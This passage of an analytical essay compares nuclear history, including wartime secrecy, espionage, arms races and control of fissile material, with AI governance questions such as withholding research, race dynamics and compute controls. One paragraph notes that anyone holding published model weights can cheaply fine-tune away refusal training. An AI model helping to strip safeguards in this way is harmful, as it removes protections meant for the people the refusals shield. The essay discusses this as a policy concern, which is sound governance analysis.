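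The silence was one of several clues. More than a year before Flerov wrote, Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had urged the Soviet leadership to start a military programme. Soviet spies obtained a summary of Britain's bomb research in September 1941, and by early 1942 they had reported that Britain, America and Germany were all doing such research. Archivists introducing a letter from Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, write that Stalin decided to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943 because of intelligence reports and pressure from his scientists. Flerov's observation probably strengthened a case that spies had already made.

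### How much the campaign achieved

MIRI's summary of Grace's conclusions says that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning that they were likely to slow it given what was knowable then. She doubted that they mattered much in the end because the German programme fell behind for other reasons, and the graphite findings, which came nine years after her report, strengthen that doubt. The summary also says that the secrecy effort largely ended when Joliot-Curie refused, but the scheme that worked was only beginning in 1940.

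Wellerstein considers the campaign more important than either the patent or the letter to Roosevelt because it got physicists thinking concretely about security and gave them their first serious system for reviewing papers. That system grew into the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. The people who built it expected it to be temporary, and even military planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war, but it became permanent. An AI laboratory that introduces publication review as an emergency measure has at least one precedent for such a measure never being lifted.

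Ord's evidence on individual secrets is mixed. The Germans worked out the use of plutonium in July 1940, two months after Szilard persuaded Turner to wait, and the British had it by early 1941. The Soviets only learned of it from spies in 1943, so withholding Turner's paper may have delayed them. But the Soviets had also overlooked McMillan and Abelson's published paper on neptunium for three years, and went back to it only after the spies told them about plutonium. Secrecy was most useful against people who hadn't thought of an idea themselves, but they sometimes missed the idea even when it was published.

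### Groves, the atomic secret and the spies

General Leslie Groves replaced the physicists' arrangement with compartmentalisation, in which each worker learned only what the job required. Oppenheimer persuaded him to allow freer discussion among the scientists at Los Alamos, where the project designed the bombs. Groves also told politicians little, and Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the bomb until he became president. This secrecy affected policy after the war, because few people had the facts to correct Groves when he told officials that the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to catch up. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had estimated three or four years, and the Soviet Union took four.

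The public belief in a single "atomic secret" made such confidence easier to sustain. Bush tried to dispel it in a September 1945 memorandum to Truman, which Wellerstein quoted to Grace. Like the atomic scientists, he thought the secret lay mainly in construction and manufacturing. He added that the government couldn't hide the underlying science from the Russians without also hiding it from most American scientists, and that espionage would probably give the Russians much of it anyway.

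Thousands of scientists were about to go home and talk, so Groves commissioned the Smyth Report, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, to make clear what they could discuss. It covered isotope separation, reactors and plutonium, and even gave the quantities of graphite and uranium oxide that the first official committee had asked for in 1939. It left out implosion, and anyone who revealed what it left out risked prosecution. A mention of one secret, reactor poisoning, slipped into the first version. Reactor poisoning happens when by-products of fission absorb neutrons, which can shut a reactor down. An editor removed the sentence from the second version, and the Soviets, who compared the two line by line, learned from the deletion that it was important. In August 1946 Congress gave secrecy a firmer legal basis with the Atomic Energy Act, which created a category of "restricted data" about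 weapons and fissile material.

Security officials were much worse at identifying spies than at guarding documents. In August 1940, according to The New York Review of Books, an army intelligence officer advised against employing Fermi or Szilard on secret work because he thought Fermi was a fascist and Szilard was pro-German. Later, according to the Federation of American Scientists, undercover agents on the Manhattan Project posed as electricians, gamblers and hotel clerks, one of them for more than two years. Meanwhile, Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a very detailed description of the implosion bomb.

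Kurchatov reviewed about 3,000 pages of stolen documents in one batch in 1944, and the Soviets estimated after the war that they had obtained 10,000 pages in total. Ord says that recruiters rarely offered money because appeals to the good of the world worked better. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets one or two years. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* (2021), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also stresses ideological motives, and argues that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb within a few years without spies. It blames the spies' success on the division of American counter-intelligence among several agencies.

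Ord bases his warning that rivals will be close behind, so AI safety work can't wait, on this record. He thinks even a group as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within about two months to two years. The lower figure fits the British research, which reached Moscow about two months after it was completed. The upper figure is less well supported, because by Ord's own dates the Soviets learned of the value of plutonium in March 1943, almost three years after the Americans worked it out in May 1940.

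Leaked ideas are also less likely to produce close rivals than it seems. The Soviets had Fuchs's description of the implosion bomb by October 1945 and still needed almost four years to test one, because they had to produce the plutonium. Theft may help a rival more in AI. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that a program adjusts during training, and a thief who copies them needs computers to run the model but doesn't have to train it.

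### Withholding AI research

Szilard needed very few people to agree. Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing the crucial neutron experiment, which required rare equipment, and one editor handled most of the important American papers. Even so, one refusal defeated his effort. Ordinary AI research has no such bottleneck. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025, and researchers post papers online without asking an editor. The situation is closer to 1939 for results that only the few companies training the largest models can produce.

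Independent rediscovery was common in fission research. Within two weeks of each other in January 1941, Fermi and Bothe burned graphite and measured the neutrons absorbed by the ash, and both were puzzled to find less absorption than they expected. A RAND Corporation study reported in Time found that Soviet nuclear physics in 1939 and 1940 was as advanced as any country's. AI researchers had a small test of secrecy in 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that produced passable English prose, and held back the largest version for fear that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists, had already published their own version, about six months after the announcement. It is hard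 to say whether the delay prevented any harm, since no great harm followed the full release either.

Companies also have trouble hiding the fact that something works, which Ord considers one of the most important atomic secrets. A company reveals this as soon as it sells a product. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering, and hid its full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, with its weights and an account of its method.

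The French objection that private copies would leak also applies to AI. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put them on a public file-sharing network. Szilard's plan to circulate manuscripts among friendly laboratories in four countries carried the same risk, although a few typescripts shared among physicists who knew one another would have been easier to control.

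Joliot-Curie's team wanted to publish first because it hoped to raise money for nuclear power. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom noted that AI companies also had reasons to publish, such as attracting researchers who wanted recognition. He thought that sharing science and code was mostly beneficial in the near term but might later make a race tighter, leaving the leader less time to stop and check for dangers. Sharing safety techniques worried him much less. Since then, competition has made the leading companies more secretive without any pact. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training compute, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason counted, and the secrecy also keeps these details from independent safety researchers.

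Whether withholding helps depends on what defenders could do with the information. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, criticized AI researchers for borrowing the norms of computer security, where publishing a flaw often lets people fix it. They asked whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and could use it, and whether defenders could find and spread a fix. By these tests, it made sense to withhold Turner's plutonium paper, since no publication could have helped a city defend itself against an atomic bomb. An AI paper on generating fake text is a harder case, because it might help forgers but might also help people build detectors or learn to be suspicious.

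An AI company can also give people access to a model and later withdraw it. Many companies now keep the weights and let customers use the model over the internet, which was still unusual when OpenAI announced GPT-2. They can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or change the model after release. Fermi, by contrast, couldn't have taken back his figure for carbon once he had published it.

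## Whether competition in AI is an arms race

Szilard pressed for secrecy because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Many people now describe AI development as a similar race, either between the United States and China or between companies. Some conclude that their own side must hurry, while others think everyone should slow down.

### Four kinds of competition

An arms race is a build-up of weapons by rivals, each responding to the other. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a numerical test, which Scharre (2021) applied to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Military spending normally grows by 4 or 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race, countries of roughly comparable strength raise it by more than 10% a year, sometimes by 20 or 25%, in response to each other rather than for domestic reasons. Scharre's examples are the naval race between Britain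 and Germany before 1914 and the American and Soviet nuclear build-up.

In a race to be first, the prize depends on the order of finish. Such a race need not involve weapons, and it can end when somebody wins. Allied physicists saw the wartime bomb projects as this kind of race, because a bomb that came second might come too late.

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Scharre points out that making a rival less safe isn't bad in itself, because it may deter an attack. It becomes a problem when the rival responds and both states end up worse off. This can happen even if neither state wants superiority and spending doesn't rise sharply.

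Companies in ordinary economic competition want customers and profit. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* describes AI mainly in these terms and suggests revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success. One company's success can hurt its competitors, but their customers may gain from it.

These categories overlap, and nuclear competition shifted from one to another. It was a race to be first from 1939 to 1945 and became an arms race after the Soviet test of 1949. Someone who compares AI to "the nuclear arms race" could mean either period, and the two suggest different dangers.

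### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

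Suppose a rival has capability 0.5 and safety 0.3, so it scores 0.2. A leader with capability 0.6 must keep its safety below 0.4 to win. Even with safety just below 0.4, the chance of disaster is about 60%.

But if the leader chooses a safety level of 0.39, it scores 0.21, and the rival can overtake it by cutting its own safety to 0.28. The leader then cuts again. How far they cut depends on enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0, a team is as happy for another team to build a safe AI as to build one itself, while at *e* = 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

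Let the leader's safety be *s*. The rival is 0.1 behind in capability, so to win it must set its own safety just below *s* − 0.1, which is then its chance of success. If it gives up instead, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the rival values that success at 1 − *e*. So the rival gives up when

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − 0.1, or in other words *s* ≤ 0.1/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.1/*e*. At *e* = 1 its safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%, while at *e* = 0.5 the chance is 80%. If *e* is 0.1 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win. In general, the leader's safety is its capability lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

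In this example both teams know each other's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also looked at teams that know only their own, or nobody's, and found to their surprise that knowledge tends to make a disaster more likely. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams at *e* = 1:

| What each team knows | Capability anywhere from 0 to 1 | Capability anywhere from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
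| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

Cutting safety is more tempting for a team that can see a close rival, because a small cut may decide the race, whereas each cut gives a team that knows nothing only a modest chance of winning. The risks in the right-hand column are lower because a wider range of capability makes skill matter more and cutting safety matter less. Adding competitors usually raises the risk. With five teams that know nothing and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

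The numbers illustrate the logic and are not forecasts. The most doubtful assumption is that the race has one winner and then stops. The United States finished first in 1945, and the competition became more dangerous afterwards. Precautions also don't always slow a developer down, because a more reliable product may sell better. The model applies to AI only if being first is worth far more than being second, and most critics of the arms race metaphor doubt this.

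### The critics

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished between an actual race and describing AI development as one. They thought that both could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They acknowledged that competition was growing, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. They hoped to find other ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation.

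Their worry has some support from later American politics. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and companies use the race with China as a standard argument against regulation. For example, when Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in 2025, he said that America should beat China through innovation, and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". This shows that the language is politically useful to opponents of regulation, but they might have opposed regulation without it.

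Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding reported in *Beyond The AI Arms Race* (2018) that a Google search for "AI arms race" returned fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time they wrote. The article reviewed a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who expected China to match or overtake the United States in AI. They thought he exaggerated China's advantages. Data about Chinese consumers, for example, might add little to military power, and a Chinese semiconductor fund with an announced size of $150 billion had invested only $12 billion.

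Such exaggeration, they argued, encourages zero-sum thinking, in which one country's gain must be another's loss. Governments might then deploy accident-prone weapons too early or spread dangerous capabilities by mistake. Chinese companies have since come closer to the American leaders, as DeepSeek's January 2025 model showed. But two countries can compete closely and still both gain from AI, so the argument about zero-sum thinking has held up better than the doubts about China's strength.

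Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of military technology, objected in 2019 that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Scharre, who quotes her, argues that AI is not a weapon like a missile or a tank and has more in common with electricity or the internal combustion engine. He also applied Wallace's test to AI spending. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Private investment was much larger, but little of it went into weapons.

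Scharre's budget figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wallace's test concerns how fast spending grows and 0.7% is only the level of spending in one year. Spending on a new weapon can also start small. American spending on the bomb was so low before the Manhattan Project that the test would have missed the start of the most important weapons race of the century. The objection that AI has many uses is harder to answer. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) concluded from AI's many uses that there would be many AI arms races, some involving violent groups rather than states, because the line between civilian and military uses would be blurry.

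Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe took the comparison with electricity further in *Engines of Power* (2021). They argued that general-purpose technologies change military strength slowly and across many activities, and favour countries with a strong industrial base in the technology. On this view, a lead of a few months matters much less than how well a country trains its engineers and spreads the technology through its economy. Countries can still lose a slow contest. Scharre notes that income per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890 but rose only 7% in Russia, and that European states used their industrial lead to take control of most of the world's land.

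### Racing without weapons

Defenders of the metaphor can drop the word "arms" without weakening their case much. The nuclear build-up was dangerous partly because each side kept responding to the other until both were worse off, and this can happen with any technology. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws this parallel between AI and the Cold War for both armies and companies. Joining the race may serve each participant's short-term interests while leaving everyone in more danger.

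Scharre rejects the label "arms race" but makes some of the best arguments for the idea behind it. A slower army may have to hand more decisions to machines to keep up with a faster one, until commanders can no longer control or stop the fighting. He points to stock markets, where automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices move too quickly, but no regulator can impose a pause on states at war. Scharre is willing to call this "an arms race in speed", in the sense that biologists use the term for predators and prey.

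He also worries that militaries will deploy AI before testing it properly, and cites the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, as a precedent. The programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Because the programme cut the tests to meet a funding deadline and not to beat a rival, the case is good evidence that skipping tests can kill people but much weaker evidence that international competition makes militaries skip them.

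*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) draws on an earlier RAND analysis, according to which the danger would be greatest just after AI makes something new possible, while people are still learning the technology's faults. Intense competition gives states a reason to deploy it during that period. This is a more plausible picture of AI competition than a race with a single finishing line, because the danger would recur with each new capability.

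*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts two assumptions that people often use to justify a race: that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. It concludes that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be sure that the other would too, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

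Which of the two applies depends on how quickly the danger grows as competitors hurry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that is slightly behind can often win by giving up a little safety, so it will be tempted to cheat even if everyone else is careful. The paper's conclusion is more convincing if any serious attempt to win brings a large risk of war or of losing control of the AI, because a state that understood the danger would then not want to race alone.

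Some officials might take the risk anyway. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a warning that governments could accept a substantial chance of catastrophe to avoid falling behind in AI, much like the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In the model, this would be an enmity above 1, where a team prefers a disaster to its rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues mentioned that case but left it out.

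### Races against nobody

A 2022 essay aimed at people concerned about AI argued that two famous American races had been illusions. One was the wartime race for the atomic bomb, which Szilard, among others, believed in. The other was the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American analysts thought the Soviet Union was about to have far more long-range missiles than the United States. One of those analysts was Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers and was then working at RAND, which advised the US Air Force. He was so sure of the danger that he didn't join RAND's generous pension plan.

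According to the essay, Germany decided against a full bomb programme in 1942 and the Soviet Union decided against a large missile force in 1958. The American efforts therefore mainly made dangerous weapons arrive sooner, perhaps by a decade for the bomb and five years for the missiles. The essay warned that AI researchers might believe in a Chinese sprint that wasn't happening and help start an American one. It advised them to check that a race exists, to be suspicious of secrecy and to remember that governments need their help.

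The historical record supports the claim about Germany, except that Germany already had a secret fission project in 1939, so Szilard was right to be afraid. The historian Mark Walker found from German records that the German army concluded in early 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time for the war, and that research continued on a modest scale. The race was therefore real when the scientists began to worry, but it had ended months before Groves took over the American project and most of its money was spent.

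Nobody in America knew that Germany had no bomb. An Allied intelligence team found convincing evidence only in November 1944, in papers captured at Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left the project around then because there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist to leave for that reason. The others had several motives for staying, including the war with Japan, but the fact that only Rotblat left for this reason suggests that learning the truth about a rival may not stop a project that has already started.

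The essay is less reliable on what would have happened otherwise. It overstates the influence of the scientists' letter to Roosevelt, and it credits Soviet spies with saving more time than the usual estimate of a year or two. Its claim that the bomb came a decade early is a guess.

Historians agree that there was no missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour. Ellsberg recalled that the secret American estimate of 1961 counted four Soviet missiles and about forty American ones. The declassified estimate from that September gives 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, still far fewer than the hundreds that analysts had feared. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

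President Eisenhower made long-range missiles a top national priority in 1955, two years before the Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed the public, so fear of a missile gap did not start the American programme. The fear did add urgency, and it gave John F. Kennedy an issue in the 1960 election. His administration learned that the Soviet Union was not ahead but still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built up its own force and had more long-range missiles than the United States by about 1970. The mistaken fear of a gap may have helped to cause a real arms race.

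The essay's recommendation of better information about rivals conflicts only partly with the finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. In the model, knowledge is dangerous when the teams are close together, because each can see that a small cut in safety might win. A team that learns it is far ahead can be careful and still expect to win. The United States was in that position in 1961, as was the Manhattan Project after 1942. Whether better information would calm American and Chinese AI developers therefore depends partly on how close it showed them to be.

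Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who with Stephen Cave wrote the 2018 warning about race rhetoric, as concluding that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence was built "almost entirely" by American actors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the story in newspaper advertisements, industry reports and congressional hearings.

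This evidence should make people cautious, but it can't settle the matter. A claim can be true even if companies profit from it. Openness is also weak evidence that nobody is racing, because secrecy can come late, as it did in American fission research. Rendall and colleagues are more persuasive when they say that China may start racing if it comes to believe the United States is.

### Where the advantage stops growing

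Zaidi and Dafoe list the levelling-off in the strategic value of nuclear weapons as one difference from AI, and it makes the AI case look worse. The American defense secretary Robert McNamara published figures in 1968 showing that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching the Soviet Union would destroy about 76% of its industry, and 800 would destroy about 77%. A state with enough surviving warheads gains little from more, and it can tolerate its rival having more too.

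In practice, states kept building past the plateau, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew until it reached about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Each superpower worried that the other's better missiles might destroy its weapons before it could fire them, or that the other's defences might stop the few that survived. The plateau made agreement possible but did not guarantee it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that one could replace nuclear weapons with AI in this history and see similar events unfolding. But the main treaties between the superpowers came after both could retaliate, and AI may never reach a comparable stage.

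Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world a decisive strategic advantage. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could provide one by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or by making missile defence work. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such efforts even by a superintelligent opponent. If he is right, existing nuclear weapons limit what a leader in AI can do, because it still can't attack a nuclear power without risking its own cities.

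Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) brings together experts who disagree on whether AI as capable as people would transform the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power in more hands, but who agree that traditional arms control suits such AI badly. Rendall and colleagues add that even a baseless fear of a first strike could make states quick to use their weapons in a crisis.

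The absence of a plateau is much less alarming in economic terms, because a country can always use more productivity and its neighbour's gains usually don't threaten it. Lawfare also questions whether the first company to build a better AI could keep control of the market, since AI products have few of the network effects that make a service more valuable as more people use it. The claim that AI's advantage keeps growing therefore supports the fear of an arms race only if the leader can turn its lead into military control before others catch up. Nobody has yet shown whether this is possible.

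### The calls of 2026 and the dialogue with China

In January 2026 a commentary in Fortune (2026) criticised Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, for stoking talk of an arms race with China while stressing safety at home. On 12 September he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian news agency ANI (September 2026) summarised its three steps as placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

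These promises are some evidence for the trust dilemma, since competitors offered to accept a constraint if others did the same. But letting evaluators in doesn't slow a company down, and the agreement on pace is still a proposal. The American government also still describes AI as a race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that his administration cites the danger of losing ground to competitors when it opposes regulation.

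Trump has also agreed to talk to China about AI. After his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, September 2026). The two governments plan to hold their next exchange by November.

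Rivals in an arms race also talk, so the talks do not rule out a race in AI, though people who deny that there is one can cite them as a sign that neither government sees AI as a contest that must end in one side's defeat. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile kept growing for more than twenty years.

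## The search for an AI counterpart to fissile material

Governments that distrust each other can still limit an arms race if it depends on something they can find, count and withhold. Nuclear weapons depend on fissile material, and most efforts to stop their spread have relied on tracking uranium and plutonium. From about 2018, some researchers asked whether AI depends on anything similar. Many of them settled on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips.

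### Fissile material as the standard

A controllable input is something that a technology requires and that outsiders can find, count and withhold. Steel fails this test. An army needs it for tanks and anyone can weigh it, but so many countries make it that nobody could keep it from a determined government. Fissile material does well on six qualities:

- Necessity. A state with neither uranium-235 nor plutonium-239 has, for practical purposes, no route to a bomb.
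- Scarcity. By Ord's figures, an American uranium bomb took about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, which at 0.7% contains only some 70 kilograms of uranium-235. The 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget that he gives for isotope separation is, in his own cost breakdown, the share of the whole Oak Ridge site in Tennessee. The three separation plants there took 51%.
- Detectability. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation that inspectors can recognise, although shielding can hide a small amount of enriched uranium.
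- Countability. Inspectors can weigh the material and measure how much of it is uranium-235. Those two numbers show roughly how many bombs it could supply.
- Few suppliers. In the 1940s only a few places had rich ore, and only a few states could build a separation plant or a large reactor.
- Difficulty of substitution. A bomb-maker can choose between uranium and plutonium, but both routes start with uranium and need heavy industry.

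These marks are for separated material. Uranium ore does much worse, and the American government bet on ore first.

### The ore monopoly

During World War II the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up the world's uranium. In September 1944 General Groves predicted that it could control 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, and Ord thinks the two countries roughly managed this. In December 1945, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, Groves claimed control of 97% of the world's uranium output and 65% of its thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into another fissile material.

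The monopoly was one of the main reasons for the twenty-year forecast that Groves usually gave from November 1945, because he believed it could delay or stop the Soviet programme. But he treated the buying campaign as a state secret, so most people who heard the forecast could not examine this part of its basis.

Bush and Conant thought the Soviet Union would need much less time to build a bomb than Groves predicted, and the Soviet test of 1949 bore them out. In the same month as Groves's ore report, they had told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that the United States could not monopolise raw materials. Szilard also thought the Soviet Union could find good ore. The project's secrecy rules kept all three from arguing the point openly.

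Groves's percentages may have been about right, but he mistook control of the cheapest ore for control of uranium. Ord points out that low-grade ore is too abundant for anyone to control in the long run. A state that badly wants a bomb will pay for low-grade ore, and it needs only a small share of world supply. The whole American plutonium programme produced several bombs from about 500 tonnes of natural uranium.

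The shortage did slow the Soviet Union. Ord lists uranium as a significant constraint on the Soviet and Japanese programmes, and Kurchatov said uranium captured in Germany brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year. Soviet mines in Central Asia and occupied eastern Europe then supplied more. Denying ore to the Soviet Union probably delayed its programme, but by far less than twenty years.

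Other mistakes contributed to the forecast, including American officials' belief that the war had left the Soviet Union too poor for such a project. Zaidi and Dafoe credit Carl Shulman with pointing out that the Soviet economy in 1946 was about 14 times the total cost of the Manhattan Project.

### The hope of denaturing

Many of the same people hoped to make nuclear fuel safe to distribute. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an international body that would supply nations with "denatured" uranium or plutonium for their power stations. Denaturing meant mixing in another isotope of the same element to make the material unsuitable for bombs but still usable in a reactor. As with natural uranium, chemical methods could not separate the isotopes.

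Robert Oppenheimer, who proposed denaturing and drafted much of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the idea to work because the plan depended on a clear distinction between dangerous and harmless activities. The report was more careful than its reputation suggests. It acknowledged that a state could remove the added isotope with complex plants, though smaller than those at Oak Ridge, and that future methods might make denatured material usable in a bomb. Groves and other scientists criticised the idea within weeks. Zaidi and Dafoe think its failure was plausibly foreseeable at the time.

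Denaturing works to some extent for uranium. Adding enough uranium-238 prevents an explosion, but a state with a separation plant can reverse the process, with much of the work already done. Denaturing largely failed for plutonium. The natural choice of denaturant, plutonium-240, makes the material start reacting too early, but a good implosion design can cope with this. In 1962 the United States exploded a bomb made with plutonium from power-reactor fuel.

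AI developers face a similar problem when they publish a model's weights. They can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train it further and undo much of that work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a detailed defence of compute as a controllable input, acknowledges that changes made after training can make a model less safe while using little compute. Removing a model's safeguards may take only a modest number of chips, which is easier than building the factory a state needed to restore denatured uranium.

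### Talent, data and algorithms

*The AI Triad* (2020), by the political scientist Ben Buchanan, gave policymakers a simple way to divide AI into parts. He wrote that machine-learning systems use computing power to run algorithms that learn from data. Adding the people who do the work to these three parts gives four candidates for control.

AI development depends on skilled people, who are scarce. They were also scarce in the Manhattan Project. Scientific research accounted for only about 8% of its budget, but Ord notes that more money could not have produced many more elite scientists in time. Even so, governments did not base nuclear control on counting physicists. Talent is hard to measure, even with citation counts, and a free country can't forbid people to think about a subject or change employers.

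Data are easier to measure but very easy to copy, and developers can sometimes replace them with computing power. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) devotes a chapter to this substitution. In 2017, for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level only from games against itself.

Algorithms are harder still to withhold. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method that now protects much of the internet. An algorithm may fit in a short paper, and anyone who remembers it can carry it across a border. An algorithm can also add as much capability as a large stock of chips, which is the strongest objection to treating compute as the counterpart to fissile material.

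*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* rates each input, and the trained model that results, on four properties. Excludability is how easily an owner can keep others from using something:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
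| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are judgements by people who favour governing AI through compute, but the ranking is hard to dispute. The table's four properties leave out substitution, though. A chip can be easy to find, count and withhold even if next year's algorithms make it much less necessary.

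### The case for compute

Hwang complained that most accounts of AI discussed chips only to explain recent progress. Researchers had worked out the fundamentals of neural networks by the 1960s, but lacked the processing power to make them useful. In a well-known image-recognition contest, no system had an error rate below 25% in 2010 or 2011. AlexNet, the first neural network in the contest, did in 2012. Hwang argued that the international supply chain for chips made hardware a matter of state power and might give governments something physical to regulate, though he warned that this opportunity might not last.

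OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Later data on a broader set of systems give a doubling time of about six months. But the price of a given amount of computing halves only every two years or more, so developers could keep up this growth only by spending much more on chips. Very large purchases are hard to hide, which makes developers easier to monitor.

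Computing power also has physical properties that information lacks. While one person is using a chip, others can't use it, and its owner can cut off a user by unplugging it. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Data centres this size need permits, power lines and large buildings, though a state could put one underground or inside a factory.

The supply of advanced AI chips is even more concentrated than the supply of nuclear-related goods. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Nvidia designs over 90% of the graphics chips for data centres. Each of the nuclear-related goods that supplier countries have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Having few suppliers also means that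 few governments need to be persuaded, and *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* lists the number of countries an agreement needs as one of the main influences on its chances of success.

Chips, however, are harder than uranium to detect at a border because they aren't radioactive. Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on radiation to identify material, so inspecting chips would require other methods, such as checking serial numbers and visiting data centres.

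### Chips as centrifuges

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares a chip to a centrifuge, a machine that separates uranium isotopes by spinning them, rather than to fissile material. It compares a data centre to an enrichment plant, data to the raw material, and the trained model to the enriched product. Several later proposals also draw on the nuclear comparison. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments track advanced AI chips and keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors, as they do with enriched uranium.

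The comparison is weakest between the two products, enriched uranium and model weights. A thief who takes enough enriched uranium for one bomb can make only one bomb, and the owner will notice the loss. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and can make as many more copies as they like. Nuclear history has no obvious parallel to the release of weights. The closest is the publication of a bomb design, but a state with a design still has to make the fissile material, as the Soviet Union did after Fuchs's leak. Someone who has the weights doesn't need to repeat the expensive step, which is training the model.

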